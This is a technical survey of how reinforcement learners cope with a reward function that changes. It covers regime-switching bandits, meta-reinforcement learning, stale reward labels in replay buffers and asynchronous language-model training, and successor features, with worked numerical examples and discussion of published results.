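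A learner also can't detect hidden modes from average rewards alone. If half the episodes use R₁ and half use R₂, the left lever gives a reward of 1 half the time, and so would a lever that tossed a fair coin on every pull. The two differ only in repeated pulls within an episode, which always give the same reward under hidden modes. When the M modes differ only in their rewards, the learner needs to study joint rewards at no more than 2M − 1 state-action pairs in the same episode.

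*RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (Kwon, Mannor and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to modes with different transitions. Its algorithm is the first that can learn any latent MDP with a small number of modes without needing exponentially many episodes in H. The number of episodes it needs matches the lower bound up to polynomial factors, but those factors are huge. For two modes, the guarantee includes S¹⁸, so it shows that learning is possible in principle but is little help in estimating how many episodes a practical system would need.

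### A regime that keeps switching

If the regime can switch at any time, no learner can approach perfect tracking. With a switch probability of 0.01, a million rounds contain about 10,000 unannounced switches, and the agent loses some reward after each one. *Regime Switching Bandits* therefore uses a weaker benchmark, an agent that knows the payoff rates and switching probabilities but has to infer the current regime from its rewards. The learner starts without knowing those rates or probabilities.

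The paper's algorithm alternates between exploring and exploiting. While exploring, it pulls levers at random and estimates the payoff rates and switching probabilities from correlations between three consecutive observations. While exploiting, it uses these estimates to update its belief about the current reward function and follows a policy that is optimal for a plausible, optimistic version of the problem. Errors in the estimates affect every belief update but do not accumulate, because each possible switch makes the belief depend less on the distant past.

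The regret against the informed agent is of order T^(2/3) √(log T), so the loss per round relative to that agent goes to zero. The variation-budget formula does not guarantee this, because the budget here grows in proportion to T. With a switch probability of 0.01 and a change of 0.6 at each switch, the formula gives a loss of about 18 per cent per round. The informed agent in the two-lever task loses only about 0.04 per round against perfect tracking. The two regimes recur, so the learner can keep what it learned about each.

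The guarantee requires that every regime be reachable from every other in one step, which excludes a regime that never changes and a single permanent switch. The regimes' lists of average payoffs must also be linearly independent, meaning that no regime's list is a weighted combination of the others.

Learning is much faster if each reward reveals the regime exactly. *The Restless Hidden Markov Bandit with Linear Rewards and Side Information* (Yemini, Leshem and Somekh-Baruch, 2019) studies a radio user who must choose a channel without knowing whether a stronger transmitter is active. The learner can recover the previous state from the reward, and its regret grows only as the logarithm of T. Regret is measured against a benchmark that also learns the previous state after each round, but not the current one.

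An agent can also get evidence about the current reward function before it acts. In *A Direct Approach for Handling Contextual Bandits with Latent State Dynamics* (2026), the hidden state affects both the rewards and a context that the agent sees at the start of each round. The agent can therefore update its belief about the state before it chooses an arm, so it doesn't need a bad pull to get that evidence.

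### When to average, infer or probe

An optimal agent weighs two things in every decision. *Regime Switching Bandits* writes the condition for a bandit as

ρ + v(b) = maxᵢ [ c(b, i) + E v(b′) ],

where ρ is the best possible long-run average reward and c(b, i) is the expected payoff of lever i under belief b. The function v measures how much a belief is worth for future rewards, and b′ is the belief after the agent sees the payoff of lever i.

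If no lever's payoff or other observation gives information about the regime, the last term is the same for every lever. The agent should then maximise the posterior mean reward c(b, i), and if its belief is constant, it behaves like the averager. The last term is also the same for every lever in the two-lever task, because both levers are equally informative. The agent should again maximise the posterior mean, but this mean changes as evidence arrives, so the agent infers the regime without ever probing. Probing can help only when some levers are more informative than others.

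Even then, the information is useful only if it stays relevant for long enough. In the earlier example with left, right and safe levers, suppose the two reward functions swap with probability q after each round, where q is at most one half. Pulling left or right reveals the current reward function, which still applies in the next round with probability 1 − q. An agent that always pulls the lever that was correct in the last round earns 1 − q a round on average.

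| Chance of a swap, q | Payoff from following the last result | Payoff of the safe lever | Best in a long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.6 | Probe once, then follow |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Probe once, then follow |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Either |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.6 | Safe lever throughout |

Below q = 0.4, the first pull earns 0.1 less than the safe lever, and each later round earns 0.4 − q more. At q = 0.01 the next round makes up the loss, while at q = 0.35 it takes two rounds. Above q = 0.4, even fresh knowledge of the reward function goes out of date so quickly that acting on it earns less than the safe lever. The agent then does best to average over the possible reward functions and pull the safe lever, although it could find out the current one at any time.

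The result depends on the agent's assumed swap rate, q, which may be wrong. Suppose an agent has fixed its estimate of q at 0.45 based on experience, and the reward function then stops changing. The agent keeps pulling the safe lever and earning 0.6, although a single probe would now let it earn 1 in every later round. The safe lever gives the same reward under both reward functions, so the agent cannot learn from pulling it that the swapping has stopped.

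## Policies that adapt to a new reward without further training

The agents in the previous section could change levers because they had a model of the regimes and a rule for updating their beliefs. Ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a policy that behaves in much the same way without anyone specifying the model or the rule. This requires a network with memory and a reward that changes often during training.

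### Two networks after a swap

Suppose a developer trains two neural networks on the two-lever task with the same policy-gradient algorithm. One takes no input and outputs a probability for each lever. The other is recurrent, meaning it has a hidden state, a list of numbers that it carries from one round to the next. After each round, it updates this state based on the lever it pulled and the payoff it received.

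The developer trains the input-free network in regime A until it nearly always pulls left, then freezes its weights and swaps the payoff rates. The network keeps pulling left and earns about 0.2 a round for as long as the new rates last. If the developer resumes training, the updates have to undo the preference for left before they can build one for right, and this happens again after every later swap.

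The recurrent network can do better, provided its training included many swaps. With its weights frozen, it keeps pulling the left lever until it loses a few times in quick succession, then moves to the right lever. Only its hidden state changes. If the regime switches with probability 0.01 per round, the ideal policy moves after three straight losses, as the belief-updating agent does. The network's policy responds to its recent payoffs, though researchers dispute whether that makes reward its goal.

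Recurrence alone would not make the policy adapt. If the developer had trained the recurrent network only in regime A, training would not have taught it to use its payoffs, and it too would pull left after the swap. Training that does produce this adaptation is called meta-reinforcement learning. Slow learning through weight updates produces fast learning through changes in the hidden state.

### Why training across regimes teaches inference

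Suppose that a fair coin decides, at the start of each training run, whether left pays at rate 0.8 and right at 0.2 or the other way round. The network never sees the coin. Training adjusts the weights w to increase the average reward over regimes,

J(w) = Σₘ P(m) E[total reward in regime m with weights w].

A policy without memory can do no better than maximize the average reward function. In a task with two levers that each give an average reward of 0.5, the policy averages 0.5 a round whichever it pulls.

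Suppose a network with memory pulls left first in 1,000 runs, and left is the better lever in 500 of them. The network loses that pull in about 100 of the runs where left is better and about 400 of the runs where right is better. About 500 runs then share the history "left, lost", and right is the better lever in 400 of them. Across these 500 runs, the network wins about 160 times if it pulls left again and about 340 times if it pulls right. Weight updates based on these runs therefore make right more likely after a loss on left. The same calculation for "left, won" shows that updates make left more likely after a win.

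The fraction 400/500 is exactly the probability that Bayes' rule gives to the right lever being better after one loss, although nobody has calculated the probability of either regime. The fraction comes from the mix of runs that reach that history. The same argument applies to longer histories, as long as the network's memory can tell them apart. A network that remembers only the last lever and its payoff can learn "stay after a win, change after a loss", which earns about 0.68 a round in a settled regime.

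Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, give the general version of this argument. Each training episode uses a hidden task θ drawn from a fixed distribution, and the loss depends only on what happened in the episode. For a network that predicts the next observation xₜ and minimises the usual logarithmic loss, the best possible predictor is

π*(xₜ | past) = Σ_θ P(θ | past) P(xₜ | θ, past).

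The weights P(θ | past) change with every observation, so minimising an average loss produces a predictor that adapts. Ortega and colleagues call the inference amortised because training does the computation in advance, and the frozen network only has to combine its memory with the latest observation. In one of their examples, a small network trained to predict tosses of coins with unknown biases arranged its memory states in a grid much like a table of the heads and tails counted so far. An optimal predictor needs only those two counts.

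A network trained to imitate experts who know the regime matches probabilities, so after "left, lost" it pulls right 80 per cent of the time. When a network is trained on total reward instead, the best policy is to pull right every time. In other tasks, the best policy may also give up some early reward to get information that is useful later.

The theory describes the best policy that training could find. Ortega and colleagues call the assumption that training actually finds it very strong.

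### Early experiments

Two papers from 2016 applied the idea to deep reinforcement learning. In *RL²* (2016), Duan and colleagues used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to train a recurrent network that works as a learning algorithm, hence the name. As *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the weights change only once every K episodes in the same MDP, while the hidden state adapts throughout. Training maximises the total reward over all K episodes, so the network benefits from exploring early and using what it finds later. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the bandit version, in which the network receives its last action and reward as input and needs no further weight updates after training.

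*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) also trained a network with memory by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks. Ortega and colleagues cite both 2016 papers for the difference between training on one maze, which teaches the solution to that maze, and training on many, which teaches a strategy for exploring new ones.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested how close such networks come to the theoretical optimum on 10 prediction tasks and 4 two-armed bandits with computable optimal policies. Each 20-step episode used freshly drawn parameters, such as the payoff rates of the two levers. The researchers trained ten networks per task, with 100 million training steps for each bandit network. In 500 test episodes, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the optimal agents, and they also coped with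 30-step episodes.

The researchers then compared the internal states of the trained network and the optimal agent. They fitted a function that translated one agent's memory into the other's, and checked whether the translated memory led to the same outputs. Translating from the trained network to the optimal agent worked well, but the reverse did not always, probably because the trained networks store more than they need. For example, an optimal coin predictor treats heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads as the same record, while a trained network may keep them apart.

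The payoff rates in these bandits stayed fixed within each episode, and the network's memory was reset between episodes. The experiment therefore shows that a network with frozen weights can learn an unfamiliar reward function from scratch. It did not test whether the network would detect a change in payoff rates partway through an episode.

### Transformers trained on different rewards

Language models use transformers, which have no recurrent hidden state but can reread the whole transcript of an interaction. In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) asked which algorithm such a model carries out with its weights frozen, and how that algorithm depends on the training reward.

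In their task, the agent has to identify the hidden target among four. It can call up to six tools, each of which returns one of three outcomes with probabilities that depend on the target. Each call costs 1 or 2 units, and the agent has a limited budget and number of calls. A correct answer earns a reward that shrinks slightly as the total cost rises, and a wrong answer earns nothing. The prompt gives the prior probabilities, costs and outcome probabilities, all of which change from episode to episode, so a fixed sequence of calls does not work.

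Wu and colleagues trained small transformers with two kinds of reward. The outcome reward came only at the end, for a correct answer. The one-step reward scored each call by how much closer it seemed to bring the agent to an answer, with no credit for later progress. They compared the trained models with reference algorithms. Bayes dynamic programming plans over all future calls and is optimal for the outcome. The one-step knowledge gradient values each call as if the agent had to answer right after it. Others included a rule that reduces uncertainty as much as possible per unit of cost.

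The table gives the distance between each model's action probabilities and those of the two main references, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The last two columns cover 1,024 situations in which the references choose different actions.

| Training reward | Distance to full planning | Distance to one-step rule | Agrees with full planning | Agrees with one-step rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.043 | 0.182 | 88.7% | 8.1% |
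| One-step | 0.219 | 0.047 | 11.4% | 86.5% |
| Outcome plus adjusted step rewards | 0.046 | 0.184 | 87.9% | 8.8% |

Training with the outcome reward produced a policy close to full planning, and training with the one-step reward produced one close to the one-step rule. In a sample of 256 tasks, full planning earned 0.770 on average and the one-step rule 0.716. The step rewards in the last row change the intermediate scores but not which actions are best in the long run, and they produced nearly the same policy as the outcome reward alone.

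The outcome-trained and one-step models seem to have inferred the target about equally well. When Wu and colleagues used a linear decoder to read the models' beliefs about the target from their internal activity, the errors were similar for both. But when the researchers raised the number of remaining calls from two to four, the outcome-trained models changed their action probabilities by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.021 for the one-step models.

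Wu and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small pretrained language model that received the tool descriptions as text cards. The outcome-trained version was again closer to full planning (0.131) than to the one-step rule (0.191), and the version trained on one-step rewards was again closer to the one-step rule (0.114) than to full planning (0.268). The same pattern held with unfamiliar paraphrases of the text, though reward fell modestly.

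In a further test, they shuffled the cards so that each tool came with another tool's description. The rewards collapsed, and every model was about 0.67 to 0.70 away from both references. This shows that the models were using the descriptions rather than habitually calling certain tools. It does not show that their inference broke down, because even a perfect reasoner would do badly with false cards.

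The hidden target did not change during an episode, and the transcript never showed a reward, so the experiment did not test adaptation to a changing reward. If a developer froze a model trained on one-step rewards and then began scoring it on outcomes, its input would contain no sign of the change, so, like the network without inputs, it would not adapt. It would keep inferring the target from the tool results and choosing calls by the one-step rule.

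### When a frozen policy fails to adapt

A frozen policy can adapt only if its input contains evidence about the current reward. If the developer hid the payoffs from the recurrent network during training and testing, the network would earn an average of 0.5 per round, like a network with no memory.

The change in reward must also resemble the changes in training. Suppose the developer trains the recurrent network only on runs in which the regime never switches. At best, the network learns to add up the evidence for each regime without discounting it, like the agent in the previous section that assumed no switching. After 600 rounds of regime A, this ideally trained policy would be as slow to change levers as the sample-average learner and would still be pulling left at round 1,000.

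A policy needs enough memory to accumulate evidence about the reward. Mikulik and colleagues replaced the recurrent networks with ones that saw only the last few steps, which hurt performance badly. In some tasks, a window as long as the episode recovered nearly all of the lost performance, while in others performance levelled off below the recurrent network's. A policy needs more memory when the rewards are more similar. If two levers pay at rates 0.52 and 0.48, a policy that compares the last 100 payoffs from each lever picks the worse one about 29 per cent of the time, even if it sees both payoffs every round and the rates never change. Weight updates can average over far more than 100 rounds.

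A policy has no reason to learn to infer the current reward if that reward changes much more slowly than the policy's memory resets. Suppose the better of two levers switches every 100,000 rounds, and the network trains on runs of 100 rounds, starting each with a blank memory. At most one run in a thousand contains a switch. While left is the better lever, it remains better after a loss, so the updates teach the network to ignore the loss and pull left again. After the switch, they slowly teach it to pull right. If the developer freezes the network just before a switch, it keeps pulling the lever that was better then, whatever payoffs it sees afterwards. A developer who revises a grader every few weeks and trains only on the current version is in a similar position. If each training batch instead mixed several graders, and the model could see some of its scores, it would have a reason to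 work out which grader it faced.

This mixing can happen without anyone planning it. Ortega and colleagues point out that an agent with finite memory, learning from one long data stream, must return repeatedly to some memory state. The stretches between these returns act like separate episodes with different hidden tasks. If each weight update draws on a long enough window of the past, the agent can learn spontaneously to infer the task, and the developer has little control over what it learns to infer. Ortega and colleagues say it is unclear how to get this kind of learning in practice when the tasks arrive in long blocks.

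A network with enough memory and capacity for a task may still not learn to use them from reward. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained recurrent networks to steer a string of symbols. The agent chose about half of the symbols, the rest were random, and in one task it earned a reward if the string ended with an even number of 1s. The same architecture learned to report perfectly whether the count was even when trained directly to do so. When trained on reward with a basic policy-gradient method, it scored 0.66 of the best achievable success rate, compared with 0.67 for random play, and its internal activity held no usable record of the count. Five times as much training made no difference, but a stronger algorithm, PPO, reached about 0.8.

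Tracking whether the number of 1s is even is unusually hard, because missing a single random symbol leaves a network with no information about the answer. In the two-lever task, remembering just one payoff raises the reward from 0.5 to 0.68 a round, so training can improve the policy in small steps. Allchin also tested 103 tasks in which, as in the even-odd task, no symbol leads from two different states to the same one. The trained network failed to recover the hidden state in 86 of them.

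Many practical systems combine memory with continued weight updates. *Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a grid world in which an agent that sees only its immediate surroundings collects mushrooms whose values may change without warning. Networks without memory gradually lost their ability to learn. Agents with a running trace of past observations or a recurrent network did better, but still worse than hand-written search strategies. Because the weights kept changing throughout, these results do not show how much of the adaptation came from memory and how much from further training.

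## Replay buffers and stale rollouts as records of old rewards

Many algorithms store past experience in a replay buffer and train on random batches from it, a method called experience replay. Each piece of experience can then contribute to many updates, so the learner needs less new data. But the buffer also holds the rewards the learner received at the time, which may differ from what the same actions would earn now.

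### What a stored transition keeps

A typical entry in the buffer is a transition: a state s, an action a, the reward r and the next state s′. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a common algorithm for robot control, learns its action values Q by reducing the squared error

(Q(s, a) − r − γV(s′))²

on transitions from the buffer. SAC estimates V(s′), the value of the next state, for its current policy, but it takes r from the buffer. If a fraction f of the stored records for some action in some state predate a reward change, the learner in effect trains on the reward f·R_old + (1 − f)·R_new for that action.

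In the two-lever task, suppose the buffer holds the last 200 rounds and the learner's estimates equal the buffer's averages. After k rounds of regime B, for k up to 200, the expected averages are

left: 0.8 − 0.003k
right: 0.2 + 0.003k.

The estimates for left and right cross at k = 100, when half the buffer comes from each regime. By then the learner has collected about 60 fewer rewards than it would have with perfect tracking, whereas the constant-step learner with α = 0.1 switched after 7 rounds. With a buffer of 1,000 rounds, the learner would need 500 rounds of regime B to switch. Regime B lasts only 400, so the learner would still prefer left at the end.

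If the learner sees only the payoff of the lever it pulls, and picks a lever at random in one round out of ten, the expected averages still cross after 100 rounds. But the estimate for the right lever then depends on only about 10 records, so the switch time varies a lot between runs.

### Old policies and old rewards

A stored transition can be out of date because the policy has changed since then, or because the reward has. Importance weights can correct for a change of policy. Let μ be the policy that generated the data and π the current one. If the learner multiplies each reward by π(a)/μ(a), the average becomes

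Σₐ μ(a) · [π(a)/μ(a)] · r(a) = Σₐ π(a) r(a),

which is the expected reward of π. The weights change how much each action counts, but they leave r(a) alone.

Suppose the buffer comes from regime A, where left pays 0.8 on average and right pays 0.2. The policy then pulled left 90 per cent of the time, and the current policy pulls right 90 per cent of the time. The importance weights are 1/9 for left and 9 for right. The weighted average is 0.9 × 1/9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 9 × 0.2 = 0.26, which is what the current policy would have earned in regime A. If the rates have since swapped, the current policy now earns 0.74.

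Large weights also make the estimate noisy, because a few rare actions dominate it. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that clipping each weight at a maximum reduces this noise but biases the estimate. In the example, clipping the weights at 2 would lower the estimate from 0.26 to 0.12.

One-step methods such as Q-learning and SAC don't need importance weights for the stored action, because they estimate the value of that action whichever policy took it. They still need a current reward label.

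### Relabelling stored experience

If the reward function is available as a program, the learner can run it again on everything in the buffer. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) does this for simulated robots. As in RLHF, a reward model learns from a teacher's comparisons, in this case of short clips of the robot's behaviour, and SAC trains the policy on the model's scores. After each update to the reward model, the algorithm replaces the reward of every stored transition with the new model's score.

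Earlier work on learning from comparisons had used on-policy algorithms, which train only on fresh data from the current policy. These algorithms handle a changing reward better but need far more experience. To isolate the effect of relabelling, Lee and colleagues tested it on a four-legged robot learning to walk, with 1,400 comparisons. Relabelling significantly improved performance, and letting the robot explore without a teacher first improved it further.

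Relabelling suited this setting because the simulated teacher always judged by the same true reward. Each new reward model was therefore usually a better estimate of a fixed target, and there was no reason to keep the old labels. If the true reward instead alternated between two regimes, relabelling would overwrite the record of the earlier regime each time.

Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when some reward labels stay frozen. They filled the buffer with 50,000 transitions from a policy that acted at random, and gave each a reward of zero. On a simulated walking task, performance was worse when these labels stayed at zero throughout training than when they were relabelled with the latest reward model. The random policy's true rewards were close to zero, so even small labelling errors seem to have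 mattered. Their explanation is that relabelling lets the bias from the wrong labels shrink over time. The labels were wrong from the start, though, so the experiment doesn't test a change in the true reward.

The method is still in use. In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control*, Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026) train a traffic-light controller on comparisons made by a language model. They relabel every stored transition after each reward model update, so that all the labels come from the same version of the reward model.

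Relabelling requires a reward that can be recomputed from what was stored. In the two-lever task, a record that the left lever gave a reward of 1 in round 300 does not show what it would give now, and there is no reward program to run again. A new grader that also scores reasoning can't relabel a buffer that stores only final answers. Relabelling also can't supply transitions from states that the old policies never visited, even if the new reward favours those states.

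### Changing the request instead of the reward

Another technique, hindsight relabelling, changes the goal attached to a stored transition. If a robot arm was supposed to reach one point but reached another, the learner stores the attempt again as a success at reaching the second point. This is valid because any point the arm reaches could have been its goal.

Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested the same idea on agents with several objectives, such as speed and low energy use. These agents receive a preference vector that weights each objective. Hindsight relabelling replaces the requested preference with the trade-off the agent achieved. In one of their examples, a hopping robot falls over after a brief shuffle, and the learner treats that shuffle as the requested trade-off.

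The study compared four algorithms in nine environments, for 36 settings in total. Relabelling reduced performance in 19 settings, by up to four standard deviations, improved it in one, and made no clear difference in 16. The main cause of the harm was "preference coverage collapse", in which the agent trained mostly on the narrow range of preferences it had happened to achieve and did worse on the rest. In the harmed settings, the relabelling agent performed more than 10 per cent worse than the ordinary agent on an average of 69 per cent of possible preferences.

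The buffer stored a separate reward for each objective, so the learner could compute the correct total for any preference, and the labels were never out of date. The problem was the choice of preferences to train on. Mixing one quarter of the achieved preference with three quarters of the requested one brought 16 of the 19 harmed settings back to normal and cut the share of preferences neglected to 6 per cent. In one hopping task, relabelling all the transitions caused a collapse, but relabelling half of them did no harm.

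This result shows that correct reward labels are not enough if the learner also rewrites the task the policy was given. It is not evidence against PEBBLE's relabelling, because PEBBLE applies one current reward to the whole buffer.

### Weighting or discarding old data

If the learner can't recompute the rewards, it can give old records less weight or drop them. How much weight they deserve depends on the size of the change. Suppose we estimate a lever's payoff rate from 180 old records and 20 new ones, and the rate changed by M in between. If each payoff has variance 0.16, the estimate that gives weight w to the old average and 1 − w to the new one has a mean squared error of

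w²(M² + 0.16/180) + (1 − w)²(0.16/20).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = 0.008 / (M² + 0.0089),

rounding slightly. With no change, the best weight on the old data is 90 per cent, the same as its share of the buffer. For a change of 0.05 it is about 70 per cent, and for the 0.6 swap in the two-lever task it is about 2 per cent. Uniform sampling uses 90 per cent in every case.

*Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern for changes in an environment's dynamics. The best weight on old data falls towards zero as the change grows, and favouring recent data helps only if the benefit of removing outdated records outweighs the harm of having fewer samples.

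In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) train an agent that predicts its next 15 observations and rewards. The agent detects a change when the prediction error moves more than three standard deviations from its recent average, then starts retraining with a new buffer that excludes earlier transitions. After the researchers halved the gear ratio of one joint in a simulated walker, the agent was walking again within 10,000 steps, or about two minutes of simulated time.

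Another option is to empty the buffer on a schedule. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) compares this with letting the buffer grow, using a vehicle that had learned to park by drifting. Just after the maximum throttle fell, the policy trained on the growing buffer still tried to drift. The policy trained with resets came to park steadily without drifting.

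Both of these experiments changed the dynamics, so the stored next states were wrong and relabelling the rewards could not have fixed them. When only the reward changes, old transitions are still accurate evidence about where actions lead, so relabelling them keeps information that discarding them would lose.

### Averaging on purpose

Developers sometimes want old rewards to keep influencing a policy, because training on a new task can overwrite what the network learned on earlier ones. A common remedy is to replay transitions from the old tasks with their original reward labels. If the agent can't tell which task it faces, this trains the policy on an average of the rewards, weighted by how often each task appears in the batches. In the two-lever task, batches that mix the regimes in their original 60:40 proportion make the learner pull left, as the sample-average learner does.

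If the input identifies the task, the network can learn a different response for each task, and replay helps it retain them all. Relabelling every transition with the newest reward would defeat this purpose by erasing the old tasks' rewards.

An algorithm can also average over old data for mathematical reasons. *Policy as Data* (2026) describes a method that bases each new policy on a historical average of estimated advantages, so old samples are part of its objective and not just outdated approximations of the latest one. Buffer length involves the same trade-off as sliding-window length, except that the bias is towards older policies.

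### Stale rollouts in language-model training

A rollout is a response, or a series of responses and tool calls, that a model generates for training. Some rollouts take much longer to generate than others, so a trainer that waits for every rollout in a batch leaves hardware idle. Asynchronous systems let some machines generate rollouts while others update the policy. The policy may therefore have changed several times before the trainer uses a given rollout.

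In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) measure this lag in policy updates, averaged over a response's tokens. They separate the lag that builds up while the model writes from the lag that builds up while the finished response waits for training. Suppose version 100 writes the first half of a response, version 102 writes the second half, and the trainer uses the response at version 107. The writing lag is 1, the waiting lag is 5, and the total is 6. If the system scores responses as soon as they are finished, the reward label's age is only the waiting lag.

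In tests with Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, raising the limit on lag slowed early learning, most clearly at 8 updates, the largest limit tested. To counter this, the method discards some finished responses when too many are waiting. This improved accuracy, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, by 18.7 per cent over unfiltered asynchronous training in the same running time. It also matched synchronous training with 47.1 per cent less GPU time.

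Other systems correct the updates themselves. *Stale but Stable* (2026) limits how far the policy moves, with tighter limits on the most outdated tokens. *BRACE* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) corrects the model that estimates future reward, and reports stable training with data 50 updates old. *COPC* (2026) corrects both the weights on old samples and the estimates of how good those samples were, and its gains persist at a lag of 64 updates.

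Policy lag can seriously hurt performance even when the grader never changes. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) replays the stored rollouts of a training run from the same starting model, in the original order and with the same rewards and update rule. This would reproduce the original run if the updates were perfectly repeatable, but the replayed policy drifted from the one that generated the rollouts, and without correction its performance collapsed.

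None of these corrections changes an outdated reward. A system could update the reward by running the new grader on the stored prompts and responses. A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no system that does this, though one may exist.

The closest example was *Learning to Adjudicate* (2026), which trains a model to judge how relevant products are to shoppers' searches. It passes replayed and fresh rollouts through the same reward pipeline, but does not describe a change of grader. If the grader did change, rescoring the replay pool would not recover responses that the old grader had wrongly rejected, because the pool admits only responses whose final label was exactly right.

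Mixing scores from two graders can distort training even when both rank responses identically. Many of these systems use GRPO, an algorithm that generates several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Suppose a group has two old responses, scored 0.5 by the old grader, and two equally good new ones, scored 0.7 by a new grader that scores every response 0.2 higher than the old one did. The average is 0.6, so training makes the new responses more likely and the old ones less likely.

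Prioritised replay could increase the influence of outdated rewards. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, most often replay the rollouts whose rewards were furthest from their group's average. If a developer corrected a grader that had rewarded a wrong answer, that answer could still be among the most frequently replayed. Their buffer removes rollouts above a certain age, which would limit how long this lasted.

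Outdated labels matter more the longer rollouts are kept and the more often the grader changes. *Video-FLAIR* (Kulkarni and Fazli, 2026) retrains its grader, which scores part of the reward, every 100 steps. If an asynchronous system changed its grader that often and used rollouts up to 8 updates old, scores from the previous grader could affect at most about 8 of every 100 updates. With a limit of 64 updates, they could affect up to about two thirds.

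## Successor features and other representations that keep the reward separate

After a learner relabels its replay buffer with a new reward, it still has to retrain its action values, because each value combines a prediction of what will happen and the reward for those events into a single number. A learner that stores the prediction separately can switch to the new reward without relearning the prediction.

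### Predicting events instead of rewards

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as a weighted sum of features:

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w.

Here φ is a list of numbers describing what happened in a step, w lists what each of those things is worth, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. In one of their examples, a factory has a stable production line but fluctuating prices, so the features φ are the quantities it produces and the weights w are the prices.

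For a fixed policy, the action value is the expected discounted sum of rewards. Since w is the same at every step, it comes out of the sum:

Q(s, a) = E[φ₁ · w + γφ₂ · w + γ²φ₃ · w + …] = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …] · w = ψ(s, a) · w.

The successor features ψ(s, a) list the discounted total of each feature that the policy will produce. They satisfy the same recursion as action values, with φ in place of the reward, so any method that learns action values can learn them.

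If the factory's plan A yields 10 units of one product and 2 of another, and plan B yields 4 and 6, then at prices of 3 and 1, A is worth 32 and B is worth 18. When the prices change to 1 and 3, A is worth 16 and B is worth 22. The learner recalculates both values with a few multiplications and no new experience of production.

With one feature per state, ψ becomes the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. Its entries are the expected discounted visits to each state, so it is an occupancy measure for a given starting point. *Reward Bases* gives the matrix form. If T holds the transition probabilities under the policy, the values of all states are (I + γT + γ²T² + …)r, and a learner that has stored the matrix in brackets can recompute every state's value as soon as r changes.

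Suppose the features in the two-lever task record which lever the agent pulled, and γ is 0.9. The agent has learned successor features for the policy "always left". Pulling left forever gives 10 discounted left pulls, while pulling right once and then left forever gives 9 discounted left pulls and 1 right pull.

| Weights (left, right) | Value of pulling left | Value of pulling right |
|---|---|---|
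| Regime A: 0.8, 0.2 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Regime B: 0.2, 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

If the agent receives the new weights at the swap, it pulls right from the next round on, with its successor features unchanged. Its expected total is 800, the same as with perfect tracking. Otherwise, it has to estimate the weights from payoffs, and with the same step size it switches no sooner than the constant-step learner. Keeping the reward separate is more useful in tasks with many states, where correcting one weight changes the values everywhere.

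### Generalized policy improvement

An agent that has trained under several rewards can keep the successor features of each resulting policy. When the reward changes, it computes the value of every stored policy under the new weights and, in each state, takes the action with the highest value under any of them:

π(s) = the action a that maximizes maxⱼ ψⱼ(s, a) · w.

Barreto and colleagues call this generalized policy improvement. They prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy in every state, apart from a loss caused by errors in the estimated values. It can also be better than all of them. For example, if one stored policy works better in the front half of a warehouse and another in the back half, the combined policy can use each where it is better.

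They also bound the gap to the best possible policy for the new reward. Let w be the new weights, wⱼ the weights under which the jth stored policy was optimal, φ_max the greatest length of a feature vector, and ε the largest error in the estimated values. Then, for every state and action,

Q*(s, a) − Q(s, a) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · (φ_max · minⱼ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε).

The bound follows from two facts. First, if the weights move by a distance D, each reward changes by at most φ_max·D, so, as in Csáji and Monostori's setting, the value of any policy changes by at most φ_max·D/(1 − γ). The optimal value may have risen by that much while the old policy's value fell by that much, which gives the factor of 2. Second, the combined policy is at least as good as the old one, except for a loss of at most 2ε/(1 − γ) from estimation errors.

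With rewards between 0 and 1, feature vectors of length at most 1 and no estimation error, the agent loses at most 10 per cent of the largest possible return when the weights change by 0.05. The swap in the two-lever task changes the weights by about 0.85, which gives a bound of 170 per cent, although the agent loses nothing. The bound is therefore informative about small changes in reward but not about large ones, which can be harmless or disastrous.

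Barreto and colleagues tested the method on an agent that crosses four rooms, picking up or avoiding three types of object on its way to a goal. The value of each type changed every 20,000 steps, 250 times in all. The agent stored a new set of successor features at each change and estimated the weights from the rewards it received. Its average return was more than twice that of an earlier method for reusing policies, which earned about twice as much as Q-learning. In a second test, a simulated arm trained on 4 target positions also improved on 8 others. The features the researchers gave it measured the distance to all 12 targets, so they already covered the new tasks.

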